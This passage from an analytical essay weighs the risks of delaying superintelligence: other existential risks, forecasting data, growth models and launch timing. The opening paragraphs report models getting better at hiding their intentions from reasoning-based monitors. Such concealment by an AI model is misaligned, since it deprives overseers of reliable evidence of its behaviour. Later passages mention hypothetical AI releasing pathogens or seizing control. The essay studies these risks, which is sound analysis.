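These results make the improvement in behaviour harder to interpret. If the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, flags could have dropped partly because the monitors now miss some misbehaviour they used to catch. More of the drop probably reflects real progress, since OpenAI reports gains on several other alignment tests. But as a model gets better at hiding its intentions, a good score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

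The agents fixed measurable faults in days, which counts against the view that safety research makes no practical progress. But none of this evidence gives a value for λ, and nobody knows how to convert test scores into a probability of catastrophe. A method that halves the rate of deception in a test might remove most of the risk if that kind of deception is what would lead to disaster, but almost none if the disaster would come from a fault nobody has a test for. More capable models can also do more damage, so the danger from launching the newest model could rise every year even if each generation behaved better than the last.

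Automated research could make this uncertainty harder to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work. Faults with clear tests are easier to catch, but somebody must also judge whether results from weaker systems apply to a stronger one, and people tend to make systematic mistakes in such judgments. AI that learns from human approval will tend to produce the errors that human reviewers miss.

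Combining the evidence is also difficult, because studies can share errors. Suppose ten studies each support the safety of a system, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be 10% if they all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think AI research will be especially prone to shared errors, because copies of the same model may do much of the work.

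Other sciences have time to correct such mistakes. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. With superintelligence, the first clear evidence of an error might be the catastrophe itself. Suppose that after ten years of delay, assessors estimate that r has fallen from 60% to 5%, when it has really fallen to 30%. The delay has halved the risk, but a government that trusts the estimate will approve a launch six times as dangerous as it believes.

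## Other catastrophes while the world waits

Extra time may make superintelligence safer, but humanity has to survive that time. Each year of waiting carries a probability h of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Most published estimates cover about a century rather than a year, and many include AI, so deriving h from them requires removing any AI risk and converting the rest to a yearly probability.

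### From a century to a year

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the probability that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. This is the fullest set of estimates by one person.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| All natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
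| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |

The last column assumes that the danger is the same every year. If p is the probability of catastrophe in a century, humanity survives all 100 years with probability 1 − p, so (1 − h)^100 = 1 − p, and

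h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/100).

Dividing the risk over a century by 100 gives almost the correct annual risk when the risk is small, but too low a figure when it is large. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that our civilisation had no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, converts this to an annual risk of 0.71%, whereas simple division over the same 97 years gives 0.52%.

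Aird also converts Ord's total for all dangers, about 17% a century, to 0.19% a year. More than half of that total comes from AI, so using the figure for h alongside r would count AI risk twice.

McAleese divides the risks other than AI into two groups. The first, which he calls state risks, consists of natural dangers, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics, and adds up to about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, he says, the world could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without much risk building up (about 3% at that rate). The second group, engineered pandemics and the last two rows of the table, adds up to about 8% a century, or nearly 0.09% a year, which is almost 30 times as much as the first.

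The two groups together put h at about 0.09%, close to the 0.1% that Binder chose for illustration. A ten-year delay would then carry a 0.9% risk of catastrophe from other causes. If a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, each year of delay at first removes about eleven times as much risk as it adds.

But the risk from new technologies probably won't be spread evenly over the century. McAleese treats it as a transition risk, which arrives when somebody invents the technology. If half the risk fell within one 20-year period, the yearly risk would be about 0.23% in that period and under 0.06% in the other 80 years. A delay during those 20 years would carry four times the risk of an equally long delay outside them.

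The estimate also depends heavily on dangers that nobody can describe well. Ord's "other" category includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. That category and the unforeseen dangers make up over 60% of McAleese's 8%. Without them, h falls to about 0.04%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that Ord put the risk from unforeseen dangers at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war, though Aird had no firm estimate of his own.

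Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were wrong in the same direction, h could be as low as 0.03% or as high as 0.3%. Aird thinks even this range may be too narrow. Ord's estimates also assume that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the dangers. He thinks the total would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual.

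### How much forecasters disagree

Other estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ enormously. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave a 2% chance that the worst engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the existential risk from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% a century. Fodor (2020) argues that Ord dramatically overestimates the danger, and puts the chance of extinction over a century at 0.0002%. Ord's estimate is more than 15,000 times higher, although it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. Fodor gives his number mainly to show how far he disagrees with Ord, and doesn't want readers to take it very seriously.

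The Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow such disagreements with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

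The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the estimates were 20% and 9%. Few people changed their minds, even though the institute offered money for persuading others.

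The table gives the median forecasts for particular dangers by 2100. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. "Specialists" are experts on the danger in question.

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
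| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |

Nuclear war and pathogens together add about 0.02% a year to the risk of extinction on the specialists' figures, and about 0.001% on the superforecasters'. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' estimate of overall extinction risk at 1%, roughly half a percentage point more than the sum of their separate estimates. Even if h includes every risk except AI, it comes to only about 0.008% a year on the superforecasters' figures (a rough figure, since medians don't subtract exactly). The tournament's estimates therefore suggest that waiting adds less risk than Ord's estimates do.

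The figures for pathogens are the least reliable. The organisers feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about these risks in separate surveys with no debate. Williams reports that only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts completed the final survey. The institute had also recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most people in their field. Across the tournament, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

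The wording of questions can matter even more than who answers them. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower if the question used odds instead of percentages. Experts who have already thought about the subject should be less swayed by the wording, but nobody tested this in the tournament. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might write 0.1% or one in 100,000 without a definite number in mind.

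The participants' record so far doesn't show which group to trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with the experts' 24.6%. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' forecasts about AI, but it is only weak evidence about the quality of their nuclear war forecasts.

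Ord has since updated his views in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), without giving new numbers. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, because emissions are heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists once considered and extreme warming now looks less likely. He thinks nuclear risk has risen. By then, Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026 with no option to renew, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

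These changes hardly affect h if Ord's original figures were about right. A tenfold rise in nuclear risk would only raise h from 0.09% to 0.10% a year. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war is most of the named risk apart from AI, so the same rise would matter much more.

### The argument from the Great Filter

One argument that h is higher than any of these estimates starts from the absence of aliens. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, presents it as Kenzi Amodei's objection to Bostrom's view that the risk of waiting is low.

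Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen a sign that a civilisation spread from any of them. Something, called the Great Filter, must therefore make it extremely rare for a star to produce a civilisation that colonises space. The filter could lie in our past, for example if life almost never begins. If it lies in our future, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails soon afterwards.

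On one way of reasoning about our own existence, the hard step is much more likely to be ahead of us than behind us. If the early steps are easy, many more civilisations reach our stage than if they are hard, so there are many more observers in our position. Finding ourselves here is then evidence that the early steps are easy.

A hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate for the Great Filter, because if it colonised the galaxy it would be just as visible as the civilisation it replaced. If a friendly superintelligence would keep its civilisation safe, the Filter must come before either kind is built. We should then worry less about AI and more about other dangers, especially those nobody has thought of.

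Nearly every step of this argument faces good objections. One member of the reading group pointed out that an AI might destroy its makers without spreading into space. Another thought the known dangers were nowhere near deadly enough to be the Filter. Ord gives humanity a five in six chance of getting through the next century, whereas a Filter might let through only one civilisation in a million. The early steps towards intelligent life may also have been hard, and philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that they were easy.

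Even a small chance that the argument is right could raise h. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity faces such a Filter over the next 500 years, with a one-in-a-million chance of surviving it. Those survival odds imply a risk of about 2.7% a year, so the argument would at first add about 0.27% a year to h, three times the estimate based on Ord's table. The 10% and the 500 years are invented, and the argument doesn't imply a date. If the Filter takes effect over 50,000 years, a ten-year delay adds almost no risk from it.

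The Great Filter argument gives some reason to think that waiting is dangerous, but less reason to think that hurrying would get us past the Filter. If building a superintelligence quickly were a dependable way past it, some civilisations should have managed it, and we might expect to see what they built. Hurrying helps only if whatever stopped them isn't something a civilisation meets on the way to superintelligence.

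### Disasters that leave survivors

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about 54 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. However, he now expects the arsenals to grow.

A war that kills a billion people counts towards h only if humanity never recovers. The extinction forecasts are therefore too low as estimates of existential risk, because they leave out permanent collapse, and the catastrophe forecasts are much too high, because they include disasters from which humanity would recover. Whether humanity recovers matters less on a person-affecting view, because the disaster is equally bad for the people it kills either way.

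It may also matter less for the long-term future than the definition suggests. Forethought points out that if a disaster killed billions, the survivors might be less democratic, less open-minded and less willing to cooperate, and so less likely to build a good future. In 2018, Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, tried to quantify the damage. He multiplied the yearly probability of a full-scale nuclear war by the average share of humanity's long-term potential that such a war would destroy.

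His answer was a loss of about 0.29% a year, three times the total h based on Ord's figures. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. The estimate of the share of potential lost came from a survey sent to 31 researchers, of whom only seven replied, including Denkenberger. This evidence is weak, but the calculation shows how a war that humanity survives could still account for most of the long-term loss from waiting.

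A lesser disaster could also change when AI arrives. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could set AI back by years even if it fell far short of a global catastrophe. Safety researchers would have more time, and in a simple model with a constant λ, those years would count as progress.

Researchers might get little done in a world at war, though, because governments would have other uses for their money and scientists. McAleese worries that war would make countries less able to cooperate on AI and more inclined to race. He thinks severe climate change could have a similar effect if people became desperate enough to try any technology that might help.

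The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is about 0.5% over ten years. As a rough calculation, suppose such a war would raise the transition risk at the eventual launch by 20 percentage points. The possibility of war would then add 0.1 of a percentage point to the risk from AI. That is small, but it is about ten times the superforecasters' estimate of the risk that nuclear war would directly cause extinction in the same ten years. If the war instead lowered the transition risk by 20 points, because the survivors became more careful, the possibility of war would reduce the risk from AI by the same 0.1 of a point.

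Covid is the closest recent test of whether a disaster makes people more careful, and the result was disappointing. Humanity united against a clear common danger, as Ord had expected, but only for a few months before people split along the usual national and political lines. Britain and the United States spent little on preventing the next pandemic even at the start, though biosecurity experts had expected a burst of spending followed by neglect. A much deadlier disaster might have more effect, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

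### Whether AI is already raising the risk

These calculations all treat h as unrelated to AI. But AI far short of superintelligence could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer systems or give governments a reason to go to war. If so, h could rise as superintelligence gets closer.

Ord argues that as more people become able to make biological weapons, it becomes more likely that someone will try to cause a catastrophic pandemic, even though very few people want to. Biotechnology was already getting easier to use, and he thinks language models are speeding this up.

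The best experimental evidence so far is a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models available in mid-2025. It found no significant difference between novices with and without that help on its primary endpoint. This counts against the idea that those models could turn almost anyone into a capable virologist, because the trial should have detected such a large effect.

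The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If 10% of novices succeed at a task without AI and 20% succeed with it, a trial of this size, split into two equal groups, would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. The trial also can't show how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory training, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

Experts are more worried than the trial alone would justify. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which AI raised experts' estimates of the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. This is a second-hand summary of judgments, and an epidemic is far less severe than extinction. If existential risk from engineered pandemics rose in the same proportion, Ord's figure would go from 0.034% to 0.17% a year, and h from 0.09% to about 0.23%. That probably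 overstates the change, because Ord's figure already allows for biotechnology becoming easier to use.

AI may also help people defend themselves. It has already worked out the structures of about 200 million proteins, compared with the roughly 50,000 that biologists knew when Ord wrote his book, and it might speed up vaccine design. But several forecasters in the tournament thought it would be easier to create a dangerous pathogen than to defend against one. Others doubted that states would want a pathogen as a weapon, since it is hard to aim and states already have bombs.

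Some of the estimated risk from pathogens may come from AI. The tournament's experts estimated a higher overall risk than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave similar estimates for laboratory leaks and for attacks by states or terrorists. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other possibilities, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. If a superintelligence did that after its launch, the deaths would count toward r. Counting them in h as well would make waiting look more dangerous than it is.

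Ord's figures could have the opposite fault and make h too low. Aird couldn't tell whether Ord's 10% for AI includes the risk that AI systems make nuclear war more likely by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. If it does, leaving out the whole 10% omits a risk that belongs in h, because a fairly limited AI could cause such a war before anybody launches a superintelligence.

The risk from cyberattacks is harder to put into numbers. Ord doesn't list it separately, and the tournament's main forecasts of nuclear war and AI don't separate it out either. A cyberattack probably wouldn't kill everyone by itself, but AI could help attackers shut down hospitals during a pandemic or feed false information to a country's nuclear warning system. Attackers could also steal a finished superintelligence that its developers were holding back for testing, which would defeat the purpose of the delay.

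War between great powers may add the most to the risk of waiting. Forethought thinks such a war may be especially likely in the run-up to superintelligence, and that the danger might pass afterwards. A government that expects superintelligence to give a rival a decisive military advantage might attack before that happens. If Forethought is right, the world should, other things being equal, keep the run-up as short as possible. Forethought does not estimate the yearly risk.

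If Forethought is right, the danger of a delay depends on which years it prolongs. Ten more years of ordinary international rivalry would add the ordinary h ten times, but ten years with a finished superintelligence locked in one country's laboratory could add far more risk. Yet in the earlier example based on Bostrom's stages, holding back the finished system for its first year cut the transition risk from 46% to 21%. Even if the risk of existential catastrophe through war rose to 2% in that year (an invented figure), the pause would be well worth it. Another year of delay after 15 months of testing cut the transition risk by less than one percentage point, so at the same 2% it would do more harm than good.

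### Whether superintelligence would end the other risks

A delay is costly only if a successful launch would have reduced the other dangers. McAleese assumes that it would remove them altogether.

The assumption is most convincing for natural dangers. A superintelligence could deflect asteroids, or help people settle other worlds so that no single disaster could reach them all. But Ord's estimates put the risk from natural dangers at only about 0.0001% a year, so protection from them is very little reason to hurry.

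Pandemics are a more important case, and a superintelligence would probably help a great deal with them too. Before Covid, a new vaccine typically took many years to develop, but scientists developed several Covid vaccines within a year. A superintelligence might develop one in days, though factories would still have to make it and people would have to agree to take it.

War is different because the obstacle isn't mainly technical. Forethought describes two ways superintelligence might end the danger. One country could gain such an advantage that nobody can fight it, or several countries could use AI to negotiate and enforce a lasting division of power. The first could replace the risk of war with a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The second depends on governments wanting a settlement. A superintelligence that faithfully obeys its owner is aligned in one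 common sense of the word, but its owner could still order it to start a war.

Suppose a successful launch removes only a share f of the yearly risk h from other catastrophes. A year of delay then adds a risk of f × h, because the world would have faced the rest of h anyway. If h is 0.09% and f is one half, each year of delay adds 0.045 percentage points of risk. The added risk could be negative if a superintelligence helped its owners invent new weapons faster than anyone could build defences, because the other risks would then rise after the launch and a delay would postpone that increase.

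People can also reduce h without a superintelligence. Ord is hopeful about machines that identify every organism in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms, and about better air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light in shared buildings. These work against many pathogens, including engineered ones, and are of little use to an attacker. If they halved the risk from engineered pandemics, h would fall from about 0.09% to 0.07% on Ord's figures, which would reduce the risk of each year spent waiting for a safer superintelligence.

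## Whether a different order or speed of progress would be safer

Delaying AI can also change which dangerous technology arrives first. During a ten-year delay, scientists might develop far more powerful biotechnology, or nanotechnology that builds machines out of individual molecules. Humanity would then face those dangers without a superintelligence to help.

Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that a safe superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to protect them from a superintelligence. People would have to survive one dangerous transition if superintelligence came first and several if it came last. This is a reason to hurry even if superintelligence is the most dangerous technology.

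Suppose, using invented figures, that launching superintelligence carries a 60% risk of catastrophe whenever it happens, and that two other technologies each carry a one-off risk of 10% unless a safe superintelligence is there to manage them. The chance of surviving all three is 40% if superintelligence comes first and about 32% if it comes last (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4).

Putting superintelligence before the other technologies helps less when superintelligence is more dangerous, because it protects people from those technologies only if its launch goes well. This order gains about 8 percentage points at a 60% risk, compared with 18 at a 5% risk. The argument for it is therefore weakest for people who accept the doom scenario.

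Bostrom points out that the argument also assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If it comes first because it comes sooner, researchers have less time to make it safe. In the example, having superintelligence arrive last is just as good as having it arrive first if the transition risk has fallen to about 51% by then. That takes less than two years at a λ of 10%, but more than eight at 2%.

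Delaying superintelligence changes the order only if the other technologies arrive during the delay. If AI short of superintelligence is driving the rapid progress in biotechnology, slowing AI would delay both biotechnology and superintelligence, and the order might stay the same.

Developing brain emulation before AI could be worthwhile even if it adds an extra transition. Brain emulation would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and the copy might keep human values. People would probably still build AI later and face a second transition. But the emulations could help control the AI, and the second transition might be less sudden because the emulations would already be fast and numerous. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's view that emulation probably makes the first transition safer but has an unclear effect on the total risk.

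### Slowing the dangerous and speeding the protective

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. For example, governments could restrict the most dangerous biological research and pay for better defences, which would make it safer to delay superintelligence rather than rush to build it before somebody engineers a deadly pathogen.

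The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. People often object that whatever can be invented will be invented, and Bostrom accepts something close to this. He thinks people will eventually acquire all the important basic capabilities if progress doesn't stop. But a vaccine that can be ready within days is still much more useful before an engineered pandemic than after it.

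In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh says markets tend to get the order wrong because a company can sell a more capable AI model, while much of the benefit of a safety measure goes to rivals and future generations. He says risk worsens when dangerous capability grows faster than defensive capacity. In biotechnology, checking orders for synthetic DNA slows the growth of dangerous capability, and monitoring waste water for new diseases adds defensive capacity.

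Gan models a similar rule for an AI company. Under the rule, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research but leaves capability research alone, so AI arrives on schedule. If the safety research turns out to be useless, customers lose some services, but the risk is no higher than it would have been without the rule.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Leigh notes that better biological modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens. The same problem arises in AI, where training language models on human approval began partly as safety research but also helped turn them into successful commercial products.

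General-purpose technologies are even harder to judge. Bostrom thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, because developers with more computing power can build AI with less understanding of how it works. He also thought computers were already good enough for many of the applications that help people communicate and deliberate. Kenzi Amodei replied that people in the 1800s could have thought they had enough machines, and that they would have been wrong but couldn't have known what later machines would make possible.

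These difficulties make fine steering unreliable, but they matter less when a project's purpose is clear. A programme to detect new pathogens is a better bet than trying to work out the ideal speed of chip development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that if transformative AI could come soon, even a few years of steering could be quite valuable, and that science as a whole needn't slow down.

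### A lever that moves everything

Suppose governments can't change the direction of progress, only its overall speed. Bostrom imagines a lever that changes how quickly technology and the large-scale structure of society develop, while daily life goes on at its usual pace. If the lever speeds up progress, people see more change each year, but they don't think faster or live shorter lives.

Faster progress reduces state risk because the world spends less time in the dangerous condition. If the world has 40 years left in a condition with an annual risk of 0.1%, it faces a total risk of about 4%. At double speed, it leaves the condition after 20 years and faces a total risk of about 2%.

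Changing the speed of progress does not necessarily lower the transition risk, r, because the world still has to launch superintelligence once. If safety research advances exactly in step with everything else, r is the same at either speed. But training researchers and finding mistakes take calendar time, and the faster world has half as much of it.

Bostrom judged state risk to be so low that a ten-year delay would add very little danger, while ten more years of preparation could make later transitions much safer. He therefore thought the speed of progress mattered mainly because it affected how well prepared humanity would be.

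### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that slower economic growth might be safer. He thought safe AI would require a deep mathematical theory in which each insight depended on earlier ones, while unsafe AI would be easier to assemble from the work of many separate teams and would benefit more from raw computing power. Faster growth supplies more teams and more computing power, so it would help unsafe AI more and leave less time to develop safe AI first.

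Yudkowsky asked whether well-meaning people should still take opportunities to speed up economic growth. He wasn't proposing that anyone sabotage the economy. He expected such efforts to have little effect and thought many of them would be risky.

The researcher Katja Grace argued that he had the direction of the effect wrong. Others thought growth affects AI risk in too many ways for this one effect to settle the matter. For example, a richer world can pay for more safety research, and countries may find it easier to cooperate when their economies aren't stagnating.

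Safety research has also changed since 2013. Much of it now consists of language model experiments that researchers can run in parallel if they have enough chips. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested are an extreme case of this. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to any part of the problem that requires a long series of insights, but nobody knows how large that part is.

Ordinary changes in economic growth probably have little effect. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If world growth fell from 3% to 2% for five years, and spending on chips fell in proportion, AI companies would have about 5% less computing power at the end. At that rate of doubling, they would be about two weeks behind. A financial crisis that stopped investment in AI could cause a much longer delay.

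### Why stopping can be more dangerous than speed

The most detailed argument for faster progress comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They start with a model in which the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. A new level may bring dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. (Unlike h, δ covers all man-made risks, including AI.)

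Adding up δ over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. The important step is to add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. The risk at each level is δ multiplied by the time spent there, and faster progress shortens that time.

Suppose the world must pass through three stages of 50 years each, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, before it reaches complete safety. These invented figures give an X of 0.25 and a 78% chance of survival. If progress is twice as fast, X falls to 0.125 and the chance of survival rises to 88%. But the next 50 years become about twice as dangerous because the world reaches the middle stage sooner, so people living through them could easily conclude that speed was a mistake.

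If the world stops at the first stage, it faces a 0.1% risk every year forever. For 250 years, its cumulative risk is lower than the 0.25 it would have incurred by continuing at the original speed. After that it is higher, and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but humanity would have to survive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

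This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against a limited delay. In the same example, stopping for ten years at the first stage and then continuing lowers the chance of survival by only 0.8 percentage points.

### How wealth could pay for safety

The first model simply assumes that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect it. Here A is the most that people could consume, and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk is

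δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the risk, and β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves and the risk falls by half.

A planner chooses x to balance present consumption against the value of survival. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so the planner sacrifices none of it and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar pattern for pollution.

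Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, X is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely; otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard figure in economics.

In this model, faster growth improves safety in two ways. The world spends less time at each dangerous level, and the planner takes more care now because a richer future is worth more. Because of the second effect, growth can partly replace patience, since even a planner who cares little about the distant future will spend on safety once people are rich enough.

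In the simulation, today's risk is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is tiny compared with what ten years of safety research might achieve. If the world also had to survive the 60% transition risk in the government's example, raising that risk to 60.4% would cancel the entire benefit of the leap. In the simulation, the yearly risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so the dangerous period lasts for centuries. The model is better suited to studying the long-run effects of growth than to making a decision about the next ten years of AI.

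### Adding the risk of the transition

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's third model allows for dangers that come from developing a technology, a case closer to the launch of a superintelligence. They multiply the yearly risk by the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If progress doubles in speed and safety policy stays the same, the yearly risk is 2^ζ times as high, but each advance takes half as long, so the total risk from each advance changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1).

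| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on the risk from each advance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by about 29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | Rises by about 41% |

When ζ is 1, each new technology is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, as in a model by the economist Charles Jones. Developing the same technologies sooner doesn't change the overall risk, but stopping development reduces it. If all the risk comes from development, permanent stagnation is the safest choice, which is the opposite of the first model's result.

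A policy response can make faster progress look better again. Suppose two dangerous experiments are each safe enough only if people halve their consumption. If the experiments happen at the same time, one period of reduced consumption may cover both. Sharing a safeguard this way makes sense for wastewater monitoring, which can catch a pathogen from any laboratory, but not for safety equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this advantage. AI safety seems to involve both kinds of safeguard, because some methods work on many models while others have to be redone for each one.

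In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can have a limit if risk rises more than proportionally with speed. A positive rate could still be slower than today's, so someone could accept this conclusion and want AI to slow down.

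Gan applies the same accounting to one AI company during takeoff. Models in use create a risk every month, while training a stronger model creates a risk that doesn't depend on how long the company takes. If a regulator cut capability research from 50% of the company's computing power to 7.7%, the takeoff would take 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each model would be in use for longer. Under all ten sets of assumptions Gan tries about how safety research works, rules that limit capability research and reserve computing power for safety lower the chance of catastrophe, by between 15 and 71 percentage points.

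In one case, delay helps even though safety research is useless. A year's pause at the very start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The company waits with a fairly harmless model while its computing power grows, then passes through the more dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. The benefit of an early pause also depends on a ζ of 1. If rapid progress is more dangerous than steady progress, the overhang of computing power could make even an early pause harmful.

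### The assumptions behind the result

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, faster progress speeds up everything that affects risk, including protections. They show how much depends on this with an example in which the hazard rate δ equals A × x, where A is technology and x is now an index of danger that falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative hazard X is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Yudkowsky similarly worries that AI will speed up while the theory needed to make it safe still takes as many years as before.

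The second model also assumes a planner who responds sensibly to danger, which governments may not do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer. Such a failure is easy to imagine with AI, because each country bears the full cost of its own safety measures while every other country shares the benefit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that an advanced AI might have its values fixed before anyone recognises the danger. If that AI were in charge, humanity's growing wealth might never lead to more safety.

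Even a sensible planner needs to be able to buy safety. The formula requires β to be greater than α, so that people can always lower the risk by giving up the gains from new technology. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, spending more may not help in time. The planner could still refuse to launch it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, faster growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

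Faster growth is not always better, even if catastrophe is eventually certain. When γ is below 1, faster growth can bring the catastrophe forward, so people lose years they would otherwise have had.

Many people who worry about existential risk believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2022 that they had mostly asserted this without a strong defence. He considered an early draft of the growth model as one possible defence and rejected it because, in that draft, risk rises with how much people consume. That assumption may suit climate change, but AI and engineered pathogens become dangerous because knowledge advances, even if nobody consumes more.

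Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the idea had received too little defence, and offer their model as one. In a footnote, they say they believe the current model is robust to the criticism of the draft. The revision answers part of the objection, because technology now raises the risk directly when people keep consuming the same share of what they could. But people in the model still reduce the risk mainly by giving up consumption. For AI, the most important sacrifice may be a few companies holding back their best product, and those companies have more to gain from releasing it when the world is richer.

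## When waiting stops paying

The government in the earlier example compared launching now with launching in ten years, but it could choose any date. Binder's 2021 model calculates the best launch date. In that model, the government should wait as long as safety research reduces danger faster than other risks add to it, and launch when the two rates are equal.

### The break-even point

Binder assumes that the yearly risk from other causes, h, stays constant, and that the transition risk, r, falls by the proportion λ each year. The government aims only to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a safe launch, after which all danger ends, and it places no value on years of life before the launch.

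If the launch comes after t years, humanity must survive both the wait and the launch. The chance of that is

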